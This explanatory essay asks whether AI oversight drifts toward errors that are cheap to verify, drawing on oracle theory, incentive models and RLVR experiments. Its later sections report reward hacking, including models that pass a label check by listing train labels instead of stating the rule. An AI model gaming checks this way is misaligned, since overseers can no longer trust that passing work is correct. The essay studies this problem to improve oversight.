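# Does AI oversight drift toward the outputs that are cheapest to verify?

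## What makes an AI output cheap or expensive to verify

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and deciding what to accept, reject or reward. The overseer can be a person, another AI system or a combination of the two. For example, a programmer might read code that a language model wrote, a second model might grade the first one's essays, or a team might run a test suite and use the score to train the next model. All of them work within a budget. An output's verification cost is the time, money and expertise it takes to establish whether the output is right, and it varies enormously. It takes seconds to see that a program crashes on start-up, but finding that a program runs smoothly and returns a slightly wrong number can take an afternoon and requires someone who knows what the number should have been.

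An overseer with a fixed budget will confirm more failures by concentrating on those that take little effort to verify. The concern is that oversight as a whole will shift toward these failures, so that nobody looks for or records the ones that take a lot of effort, and that this shift will then reinforce itself.

### The oracle problem

Software testers ran into this difficulty decades before language models. Testing a program means running it on a chosen input and comparing the output with the correct one, which requires some way of knowing what is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues), a survey of research from 1978 to 2012, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker observed that for some programs nobody has an oracle. People write these programs to find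 answers they don't already know. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) adds that conventional testing techniques fail on such programs because they assume an oracle is always available.

When writing a test, producing the input is easier than working out the expected output. *Nexus* (2025) describes a small experiment in which researchers had GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, write tests from plain-language task descriptions, then traced each wrong test to its cause by hand. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, 88.89% of the wrong tests had the wrong expected output and 11.11% had a bad input. The pattern held on all seven benchmarks. A current model would write fewer wrong tests, but the split between the two kinds of mistake may well persist.

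An oracle can be unreliable in two ways, which Barr and colleagues define by comparison with an imaginary ground-truth oracle G that always gives the right answer. An oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). An unsound oracle passes work that is wrong (a wrong acceptance), and an incomplete one reports faults that do not exist (a false alarm). Papers on AI graders tend to call wrong acceptances "false positives", while papers on bug reports use the same term for false alarms. In general, an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

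### A discount function with a quiet fault

Suppose an online shop wants a function that takes 10% off the whole order when the total exceeds $100. An AI model writes one that adds up the basket item by item and takes 10% off the current item whenever the running total, including that item, exceeds $100. The discount therefore applies only to the item that crosses the threshold and the items after it.

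| Basket | Correct price | Price from the faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $150 | $135 | $135 |
| $80, $40 | $108 | $116 |
| $60, $60, $30 | $135 | $141 |

The code passes a test with a single $50 item, and it passes one with a single $150 item because that item crosses the threshold on its own. A tester who tries these two orders has run both branches of the code and seen two correct prices. This is a logic-level failure, meaning the program runs normally but doesn't do what its owner intended. Whether anyone catches it depends on the oracle.

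An **exact oracle** gives the right verdict on every output it covers. For the shop, it is one line that adds up the prices, multiplies by 0.9 if the sum is over 100, and compares the result with the output. But whoever writes that line has already written the correct function, so checking takes as much work as doing the task. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, saves mathematicians more work. OpenAI published a Lean version of its proof that a smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can check that version by machine without trusting the company. However, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a review of one release of such proofs by the company noze, notes that a person still has to read the statement in Lean and judge whether it is the conjecture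 in the title. If the conjecture was mistranslated, Lean can accept a valid proof of a different theorem without showing an error.

A **crash oracle**, such as a memory sanitizer, reports only crashes and illegal memory access. A memory sanitizer monitors a running program for reads and writes outside the memory it may use. Barr and colleagues class such checks as implicit oracles, which need no specification or knowledge of the subject and work on nearly any program. The rare exceptions include tools for finding crashes, which are supposed to cause them. The overseer doesn't need to know that the program is a checkout. Testers can therefore pair a crash oracle with fuzzing (feeding a program random inputs) and leave the tests running overnight. A sanitizer run on the discount function reports nothing for any basket in the table.

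A **partial oracle** can show that some outputs are wrong but cannot show that an output is right. For example, the shop might check that the charge is between 90% and 100% of the listed total. For the $80 and $40 basket, that range is $108 to $120, so a charge of $130 fails and the charge of $116 passes. Other partial oracles are stricter, such as the metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs must relate when the tester changes the input in a known way. Barr and colleagues use "partial" a little differently, for an oracle that works on only some inputs.

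A **human oracle** is a person who judges whether an output is correct, such as someone who looks at $116 and objects that it should be $108. People remain the last resort because they know things about the shop that no document records, but they are slow and fallible. Barr and colleagues cite an experiment by Staats and others in which people sorted rules that a tool had inferred automatically from Java programs, and misjudged half of the incorrect ones. *DeepFact* (2026) hid claims with known answers among those that PhD-level specialists were checking in AI-written research reports, and describes the specialists' verification as unreliable. Presentation also makes some difference. In another study in Barr and colleagues' survey, people judged test results faster and more accurately when the input strings resembled real language.

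AI models can now write an oracle or act as one, and when they do, it matters what the verdict is based on. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviewed 83 peer-reviewed studies of such systems and found that 42 reach their verdict without a specification. In 17 studies, the verdict is based on the existing code or its tests. An oracle of that kind would record the faulty function's $116 as the expected price, so it would catch later changes but never the original mistake. In another 17, the verdict is based on what the model learned in training. No study relied mainly on crashes, but the review excluded work in which a crash or a log was the only sign of failure, so this is weak evidence that AI testers no longer rely mainly on them.

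### Why some work is hard to check

An output can be hard to verify for several reasons, and the difficulty depends more on the particular claim than on the whole task. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) shows this with logic puzzles that give a list of clues about who lives where and owns which pet. To refute the claim that the Dane owns the dog, a solver must find a set of clues that cannot all hold if the claim is true. The paper measures how hard a claim is to verify by the smallest number of clues needed. One clue may be enough to refute the claim about the dog, while refuting the claim that the Dane owns the cat, in the same puzzle, may require combining five.

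An output is cheap to verify when checking it takes much less work than producing it. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as the standard example, since a filled grid takes moments to check, and the sum of two 900-digit numbers as a case where checking takes about as much work as solving. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar divide when AI models did the checking. Sudoku was easy to verify, while matrix products and factual recall offered no shortcut because a model needed essentially the same knowledge to verify an answer as to produce it. Wei adds that people can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases, which takes effort at first but leaves almost no work for each later check.

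If nobody has prepared such a thing, the check may simply be expensive. An auditor could review the shop's whole discount policy and every line of the checkout code, but it would take a week of skilled work. More money or cheaper AI reviewers would help.

Spending more money helps less when a check is slow. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to evaluate in a general population. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats delayed feedback as a limit on verification, alongside human time. A slow check does at least produce an answer eventually, as when a forecast turns out to be right or wrong.

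Some checks are unsafe to run. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses research on whether an advanced AI system would cause serious harm if given the chance. Testing this directly would mean giving the system that chance, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much the substitutes reveal, which is harder to determine than the result of any single test.

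In other cases the goal is unclear. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who write test tasks for AI, offers a rule of thumb: if two experts read the description and each writes a checking program, any solution that passes one should pass the other. The shop's request fails this test because it leaves unclear whether the $100 includes tax. Real benchmarks have the same defect. *SpecGuard* (2026) examined 349 disputed tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues for AI systems to fix, and classed some of the disputed tests as "off-issue" because nothing in the task description determines the behaviour they check. Even a faithful reading of the description may not settle such a dispute.

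Experts may also disagree after reading the same evidence with the same goal in mind. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that missing context would resolve from uncertainty that comes from subjective disagreement. The tax question is the first kind, since the shop's owner can answer it in an email. Whether the checkout page is pleasant to use may have no answer that all competent judges accept. Work that lacks a clear criterion can still be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people readily recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to specify what makes it one. They worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong.

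These differences affect how clearly we can identify a miss, meaning a real fault that goes unreported. When a check is expensive or slow, the fault is still definite, and someone could in principle count it later. When the goal is unclear or people continue to disagree, the number of misses is also in dispute.

### Skew and drift

A skew is a fixed tilt of oversight toward failures that take little effort to verify. If the shop's engineers run a sanitizer every night but examine prices by hand only once a year, their bug list will contain too few pricing faults, by about the same margin each year. Drift is a skew that grows because oversight follows its own earlier findings or rewards. The engineers would cause drift if they divided each month's effort according to the previous month's bug list.

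*Good Benchmarks* tells task writers to reject anything with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". That is sensible advice for getting a reliable score, but the resulting benchmark can't reveal failures on the tasks it excludes. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing evaluations of AI capability already include too few tasks with unclear goals or results that are hard to check.

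Reporting can also bias oversight toward errors that are easy to document. A fuzzer provides each crash with the input that caused it, so the report is nearly finished. A reviewer who finds $116 suspicious has to reconstruct the discount policy before filing a report, and may decide not to file one.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check such as a test suite determines the reward, so a model that wrote the faulty discount function would earn full marks from the $50 and $150 tests. Human approval can also reward undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when training optimises AI research to satisfy reviewers, the errors that survive tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

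*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that a small difference can start a drift. Its model has one police officer and two districts. An urn holds balls of two colours, which represent the crimes on record in each district. Every day a ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes, and if the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If the urn holds *a* balls for the first district and *b* for the second, and their crime rates are *p* and *q*, the chance that the next new ball belongs to the first district is *ap* / (*ap* + *bq*). Each district's crime rate is multiplied by its existing record, so a lead compounds. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer's visits end up entirely in the second district. When the rates are equal, the long-run split is random, and its distribution depends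 only on the balls in the urn at the start.

The urn records only discoveries, so the model also applies when some faults are harder to verify than others. Crash faults and logic faults can take the place of the districts. If both are equally common but a tester can confirm ten crashes in the time one logic fault takes, the discovery rates differ tenfold, and by the same arithmetic all the effort goes to crashes.

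Testing teams differ from the urn model because a manager can set aside a week for billing code, and customers complain. Ensign and colleagues also modelled crimes reported by residents, and found that these reports weaken the loop without removing it. With crime rates of 10% and 11% and half the weight on residents' reports, their formula gives the second district about 53.6% of visits, compared with 100% without the reports and a correct share of 52.4%. This result assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate. The equivalent assumption is doubtful for software, because a customer who notices a checkout crash may not notice an $8 overcharge.

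### Other explanations for a lopsided record

If four fifths of the faults on a bug list are crashes, that may be because crashes are more common than logic-level failures in those programs, and not because they are easier to verify. We can't tell from the list alone, because in the urn model two equally common kinds of fault can produce almost any split.

Crashes may also be more harmful, in which case prioritizing them makes sense. An illegal memory write can let an attacker take over a machine, which is worse than a single $8 overcharge. But the overcharge can do more harm if the shop repeats it on a million orders.

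Crashes may also be easier to find, and this explanation is the hardest to separate from verification effort. Finding a fault means hitting on an input that triggers it, while verifying it means recognising that the output is wrong. The discount fault is easy to trigger, since many ordinary baskets with several items will do it, but hard to recognise without knowing the policy. A crash that occurs only with exactly 65,536 items in the basket is hard to trigger but easy to recognise. However, a crash oracle, which detects crashes automatically, lets a machine try millions of inputs unattended. Easy verification therefore reduces the effort of searching too, and a count of confirmed bugs does not show which reduction in effort produced the tilt toward crashes.

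## What economic and incentive models predict

An overseer that spends its budget optimally can still find mostly the bugs that are cheapest to find and confirm. Suppose a program contains 100 crash faults and 100 logic faults. Each crash fault does 1 unit of harm and costs $50 to find and confirm, while each logic fault does 3 units of harm and costs $500. Each dollar therefore removes 0.02 units of harm when spent on crash faults and 0.006 when spent on logic faults. With $10,000, the best plan is to find all the crash faults for $5,000 and spend the other $5,000 on ten logic faults. Crash faults then make up 91% of the findings (100 of 110), and 270 of the 400 units of harm remain, all from logic faults.

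This skew is efficient, because starting with logic faults would have removed 60 units of harm instead of 130. The order should change only if a logic fault cost less than $150 to find and confirm, or did more than 10 units of harm.

### When the next budget follows the last bug list

If a manager then divides the next $10,000 in proportion to those findings, $9,091 goes to crashes, although none are left to find, and $909 goes to logic faults, which is enough to find one. Spending the whole $10,000 on logic faults would have found 20. The skew in the findings has therefore made spending drift toward crashes.

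How long the damage lasts depends on which findings the manager counts and whether new faults keep appearing. The table shows how many logic faults the team finds in each round if it can't move money between the two searches or carry it over to the next round.

| How the manager sets the budget after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By remaining harm per dollar, no new faults | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
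| By the previous round's findings, no new faults | 10 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| By all findings so far, no new faults | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| By the previous round's findings, 100 new faults of each kind every round | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the manager wastes one round, sees that the crash search found nothing, and recovers. In the last row, the manager never recovers, because new code keeps adding crashes and the crash search always looks productive. By the third round, the money left for logic faults is too little to find even one, while the best plan would have found ten every round. A team whose AI models write new code every day is closer to the last row than to the second. To do better, the manager would need to know roughly how much harm remains, which a bug list can't show but a random audit might.

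### Paying for what can be measured

The manager above makes an accounting mistake, but *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies a problem that arises even when the person in charge understands the situation perfectly. Its main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher may neglect curiosity and creative thinking to improve basic skills.

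A reviewer should look for both crashes and logic faults, and puts effort *t*₁ into crashes and *t*₂ into logic faults. The employer gets a benefit *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the reviewer bears a private cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer can measure only the crash work, with random error of variance σ². Pay is a fixed sum plus a reward rate α for each unit of measured crash work. Subscripts show the effect of a little more effort. *C*₁ is the cost of slightly more crash work, and *C*₁₂ is how much that extra crash work raises the cost of slightly more logic work.

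The reviewer does more crash work until the burden of doing a little more equals the reward, so *C*₁ = α. Logic work earns nothing extra, so the reviewer does it only until doing more would be a burden, at *C*₂ = 0. The model assumes that people do some good work without extra reward, out of interest or pride.

If the employer raises α, the reviewer does more crash work and adjusts logic work to keep *C*₂ at zero. This means *C*₁₂ d*t*₁ + *C*₂₂ d*t*₂ = 0, so each extra unit of crash work changes logic work by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units. When *C*₁₂ is positive, the two tasks compete for the reviewer's effort, and raising α reduces logic work.

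The employer's best rate maximises the joint surplus *B* − *C* − ½*r*α²σ². The last term is the cost of exposing the reviewer to luck, where *r* is the reviewer's aversion to risk. A small rise in α increases crash work by 1/(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂). Putting both responses into the surplus and setting its derivative to zero gives

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

This agrees with Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, which they derive by a different method. They solve for the reward rates on both tasks, then let the error in measuring the second task grow without limit.

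In the numerator, *B*₁ is the value of a little more crash work, and *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the value of the logic work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate when the measure is noisy or the reviewer dislikes risk, and more so when effort responds weakly to pay.

With a perfect measure of crash work (σ² = 0), the denominator is 1. Suppose *B*₁ is 1 and each extra unit of crash work displaces half a unit of logic work. If logic work is also worth 1, the best reward rate is 0.5. If it is worth 2, the best rate is zero, even though the employer can measure crash work exactly. If it is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, which means penalizing workers for finding crashes.

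The prediction reverses when *C*₁₂ is negative, which makes the tasks complements. For example, a reviewer may have to build a working copy of the checkout to reproduce a crash, and that copy also makes prices easier to test. If each extra unit of crash work now leads to half a unit more logic work, and both are worth 1, the best rate rises to 1.5. The tasks are complements in this sense only if doing one makes the other easier, not just because a shop needs both a stable checkout and correct prices.

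At the other extreme, the reviewer has a set number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided between tasks. Any reward for finding crashes then leads the reviewer to spend every hour on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this form is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. For oversight, that might mean one team looks for crashes, with pay linked to findings, and a separate team checks logic on a salary.

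The employer in the model knows what the unmeasured work is worth and weakens the reward to protect that work, so the theory itself does not predict neglect. Neglect follows when someone sets the reward strength α too high, perhaps because the losses never appear on a bug list.

### The same model with an AI as the worker

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI training. In this version, a model divides a fixed amount of computation among several qualities of its output, and training rewards only some of them. A rewarded quality gets the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, where *r* is now the reward on that quality, *w* is its value to the developer, and λ is how strongly the reward drives behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aim. An unrewarded quality gets only (1 − λ)*w*.

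For two equally valuable qualities with *w* = 1, a reward of 1 on one of them and λ = ½, the weights are 1 and ½. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the ideal split of effort is 50–50, but the model's split is 80–20. The paper claims only that a model behaves as if it calculated this way, not that it actually does.

Under the fixed budget, computation spent on one quality has to come from another, whereas *C*₁₂ leaves this open. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the same reasoning effort can improve both accuracy and coherence. They argue that such overlaps weaken the distortion without removing it, but they don't prove this. If the overlap were strong enough, rewarding one quality could improve the other, much as with the working copy of the checkout.

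They also predict that the problem will grow as AI agents get more tools. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 things to check and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A team that writes five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. This growth doesn't depend on what oversight found earlier, so it isn't drift in the sense used above.

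The count may exaggerate the difficulty, because a single check on the final price would catch a wrong discount whichever pair of tools caused it. Wang and Huang reply that one overall score lets the model improve in only one direction. That limits how much a model can learn from the score, but it matters less to an overseer who only needs to know that the price is wrong.

### When a worker stops checking

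Nobody has to reward crash-finding for hard checks to disappear. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves. The chance of success is

*p* = (1 − *d*)*p*ᵥᵥ + *dp*ₐ + *d*(1 − *p*ₐ)φ(*s*)*p*ᵥᵥ,

where *d* is the chance of delegating, *p*ᵥᵥ and *p*ₐ are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(*s*) is the share of AI errors that checking effort *s* will catch.

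In the paper's illustrative settings, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and a failure subtracts 6. For the employer those figures are 14 and 12, and the employer also bears 30% of the worker's effort. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 in effort, delegating without checking raises the worker's payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 but lowers the employer's from 6.75 to 4.9. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors will delegate without checking, even if they are neither lazy nor deceived, because the effort of checking outweighs the gain. A better checker, who can catch 58% of the AI's errors for an effort of 0.68, raises the success rate to 80% and the employer's payoff to about 8.5.

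The model also predicts sudden changes in delegation. The worker's payoff is linear in *d*, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight change in skill can switch the best choice from one to the other.

Huang and colleagues compare workers of different ability, but the same arithmetic applies to one worker facing different faults. A reviewer with a memory sanitizer is good at checking for crashes but may be bad at checking prices, and so would confirm that the checkout runs and let the prices through unchecked. The main model treats each task separately at a single point in time, so it can explain why oversight favors outputs that are easier to verify, but not why it would drift toward them over time.

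### Output that outruns checking

Catalini and colleagues move from one worker to a whole economy. For each task they compare the cost of having AI do it with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost to automate. The cost to verify is

*c*ᴴ = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the verifier's wage, *t* is how long the truth takes to emerge and *S* is the verifier's experience. The wait counts as a cost because someone is responsible for the outcome in the meantime. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good bet. Experience shortens the check, but an expert who works twice as fast and charges three times as much makes it 50% more expensive.

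The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. It's an imperfect gauge of risk, because the two shares may cover different tasks. If AI can do 60% of tasks and people can verify 60%, the gap is zero, but the overlap could be as small as 20% of tasks, leaving another 40% that AI can do but people can't verify affordably. The paper's verifiable share is a better measure, which counts only the tasks that AI can do affordably and people can also verify affordably.

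Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between the cost of automating work and the cost of verifying it to widen, because computing power lowers the first and doesn't appear in their formula for the second. This prediction rests partly on a definition. They count any check that can run automatically, such as a unit test, as execution rather than human verification, so human verification includes only the checks that machines can't do yet. They also expect AI to take over the junior work through which people become good verifiers.

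The evidence that the gap between AI output and human verification is widening is stronger for output than for verification. In the MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports the researchers' observation that AI coding tools went from 4.4% to 71.7% on SWE-bench in a year. That is rapid growth, but SWE-bench is scored by automatic tests, so the figure describes work that was already easy to check. The article gives no matching figures for the cost of human verification. Catalini also warns in the article that using AI to check AI can create false confidence when both systems share the same assumptions. If AI checkers make different mistakes from the models they check, the gap could narrow.

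### Training on whatever can be checked

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei states the verifier's law: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. An automatic check can score a model's attempts, and training then reinforces the ones that score well. Wei lists five properties that make a task easier to train on: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and answers can be ranked instead of just passed or failed. For example, the problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons has all five.

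The essay supports this by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. It also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That weakens the evidence, because researchers would have little record of progress on hard-to-verify tasks even if there had been some.

The law concerns what AI learns to do, and its effect could be either to shift oversight away from crashes or to keep it there. If training on crash checks removes most crashes from AI-written code, searches for crashes will start to find nothing, and even a manager who bases spending on last month's findings will move money to logic faults. If models write so much code that crashes remain plentiful, that manager will keep spending the money on crashes.

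*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is more pessimistic. Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes or persuading someone, with the harder goals behind them, such as preventing crime or helping someone work out what is true. Trial and error works well on the easily measured goals, and machine learning makes it far more powerful, so he expects society to get better at those goals much faster than at the harder ones.

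People can notice this and choose better measures, which Christiano expects to work for a while. As the systems grow more complex, though, choosing the measures also becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning. People then use trial and error for that too, again guided by something easy to measure. For example, a software company might notice that its AI reviewers miss logic errors and start rewarding reports of them. The reviewers could then learn to file the reports that staff find easiest to confirm, and a new target for report quality would have the same weakness.

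In Christiano's scenario, people gradually lose the ability to judge what unmeasured work is worth. The 1991 model lacks this reason for drift, because its employer knows what the work is worth and so protects it. Christiano's essay is a forecast, with no equations, data or estimate of how quickly people would lose this ability.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Much of the optimism about overseeing AI rests on the idea that checking work is easier than doing it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this isn't true in general. People get the intuition from puzzles such as solving equations, which belong to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Because these puzzles come from a class defined by easy checking, they are little evidence that checking is easier in general.

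His counterexample uses computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, but no algorithm can always determine whether an arbitrary program halts.

An overseer can often avoid this problem by refusing to judge arbitrary programs. If the task is to supply a program that halts, the overseer can accept only programs that have no loops or come with a short proof that they halt. Good engineers do something similar when they keep code simple enough to review. But this also means that the overseer accepts the outputs that are easiest to verify. That restriction does little harm for checkout code, but more when the most useful answer has no version that is easy to check.

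Showing that a program has no faults is very hard, but confirming one particular fault can be easy once someone has pointed it out. A reviewer who learns that a basket of $80 and $40 items produces a charge of $116 can check it with the discount policy and a minute of arithmetic. Most of the $500 in the budget example may therefore be the cost of searching. If an AI critic did the search and brought the total per fault down to $100, the best plan would be to spend all $10,000 on finding the 100 logic faults instead. The bug list would then contain no crashes, and the remaining harm would fall from 270 to 100.

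Confirming individual faults doesn't establish that none are left. Wentworth adds that some flaws may be hard to confirm even once pointed out, and that people would mostly fail to notice them. Having seen few such flaws is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

### Whether cheap checks free time for hard ones

Cheaper checks might reduce the skew by leaving more of the budget for everything else. In the budget example, suppose better fuzzing cuts the cost of finding a crash from $50 to $5. Finding all 100 crashes then costs $500, and the other $9,500 pays for finding 19 logic faults instead of 10. The crash share of findings falls from 91% to 84%, and the remaining harm falls from 270 to 243.

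Making crash faults cheaper to find frees time for logic faults only if the overseer runs out of crash faults before the budget is spent. Suppose the program has 2,000 crash faults. At $50 each, the overseer finds 200 of them and no logic faults. At $5 each, it finds all 2,000, but this uses the whole budget, so it still finds no logic faults. Spending everything on crash faults is still the best plan for reducing harm.

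Catalini and colleagues offer some formal support for the optimistic view, though their paper as a whole is a warning. They treat measurable and unmeasurable work as complements in production, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose both carry equal weight and a person has 40 hours to divide between them. Without AI, the best split is 20 hours each. If AI supplies the equivalent of 20 verified hours of measurable work, the person should spend 30 hours on unmeasurable work. If AI supplies 40, the person should spend all their time on unmeasurable work. This calculation ignores the time people need to gain experience.

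It also assumes that the person chooses the split to maximise total output. A reviewer whose pay depends on confirmed crashes has a reason to spend the freed hours running more fuzzers. Quick checks leave time to look for harder faults, but whether reviewers use it that way depends on how they are rewarded.

### Assumptions that remain untested for AI

For models in training, the most important unknown is the sign of *C*₁₂. A teacher has limited hours, so time spent on one subject is taken from another. But training changes the model itself, so practice on problems with automatic checks might improve skills that no check measures, or it might teach the model to satisfy the check and neglect the rest. Experiments that train models on automatic checks provide direct evidence on this, but none of the theoretical papers measures it. Wang and Huang leave controlled tests of their predictions to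 future work, including one that would give the same model more tools and see whether its unrewarded qualities get worse.

The unpaid effort in the 1991 model is also hard to map onto AI training. A teacher may care about curiosity whether or not a test measures it. An AI model would have to get the equivalent from earlier training or other rewards, and λ is a guess until someone estimates it by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation. Risk aversion has no obvious counterpart in training either, but this matters less because setting *r* to zero removes only the penalty for noise, and the tasks still compete.

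The drift in the budget example occurs only if managers set budgets by counts of confirmed findings, and none of these works shows that AI developers do. A company that divides its budget by estimated harm, or sets aside a fixed amount for logic faults, would still have the efficient skew of the first round but would not drift afterward. The delegation model assumes that reviewers weigh effort against reward task by task. Professional pride or a rule requiring a second reader could keep them checking long after the model predicts they would stop.

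## Experiments that train models on automatic checks

Several groups have trained models on one check and graded them with a stricter one to find out what happens to the qualities the first check misses. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard way to train language models on mathematics, code and logic.

### How a check becomes a reward

In each training step, the model receives a task and writes several answers to it, often eight. An automatic check, such as a test suite, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each answer with the others in its group. Answer *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, gets the score

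*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

The method adjusts the model so that answers with a positive score become more likely and answers with a negative score become less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the online shop's discount function. Two are correct, two have the fault of discounting items one at a time, and four crash. If the tests are a single $50 item and a single $150 item, four attempts pass. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct and faulty functions all score +1 and the crashes score −1. If the tests also include the basket with $80 and $40 items, only the two correct attempts pass. The correct functions now score +1.73 and the faulty ones −0.58, so training makes the fault less common instead of more common.

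A check that makes random mistakes does less damage than one that always misses the same fault. If a check gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time at random, a correct program gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one gets 0.1, so training still favours correct programs. But a test suite without the two-item basket accepts the faulty discount function every time, so the function gets the same reward as correct code. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites work by Plesner and others in which RLVR tolerated up to 15% random error with little loss, and points out that a persistent wrong acceptance does not average out.

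*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) built persistent errors into the check for a simple task. Learning was slower, levelled off early or collapsed, depending on the pattern of errors. The overall error rate did not predict which outcome would occur, so a developer who knows that a check is 95% accurate still knows little about the effect of training on it.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

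In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to give a short logical rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A model can also answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", which matches the labels but doesn't explain them.

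A check that only compares labels accepts both answers. To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars (train0 became t1, for example) and left the colours and other attributes unchanged. Renaming the trains shouldn't affect whether a rule works, which makes this a metamorphic relation. The rule about red cars still produces the right labels, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed before the renaming and failed after it. Some shortcuts looked like rules, such as one saying that a train is eastbound if it has any of certain named cars.

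Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The table gives the number of shortcuts in each tier, and the last column gives the share of Hard puzzles for which the model found a real rule.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
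| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

The eight models without RLVR, which include GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, took no shortcuts, but Helff and colleagues had to presume which of OpenAI's models had gone through RLVR. The two OLMo-3 models went through RLVR and also took no shortcuts, so RLVR doesn't always produce shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer and took 13 shortcuts.

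Shortcuts became more common as the puzzles got harder. GPT-5 nano accounts for 368 of the 500 shortcuts in the table, so the totals mostly reflect one small model, but GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern. Letting GPT-5 mini reason for longer increased both shortcuts and real solutions. On the Hard puzzles, going from low to high reasoning effort added 59 shortcuts and about 90 correct rules.

These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the label check and the other with the renaming check. In the label-check run, the label and renaming scores rose together until about step 250. After that the label score kept rising while the renaming score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points (the maximum reward was 10) and still growing.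 In the renaming-check run, the gap stayed near zero.

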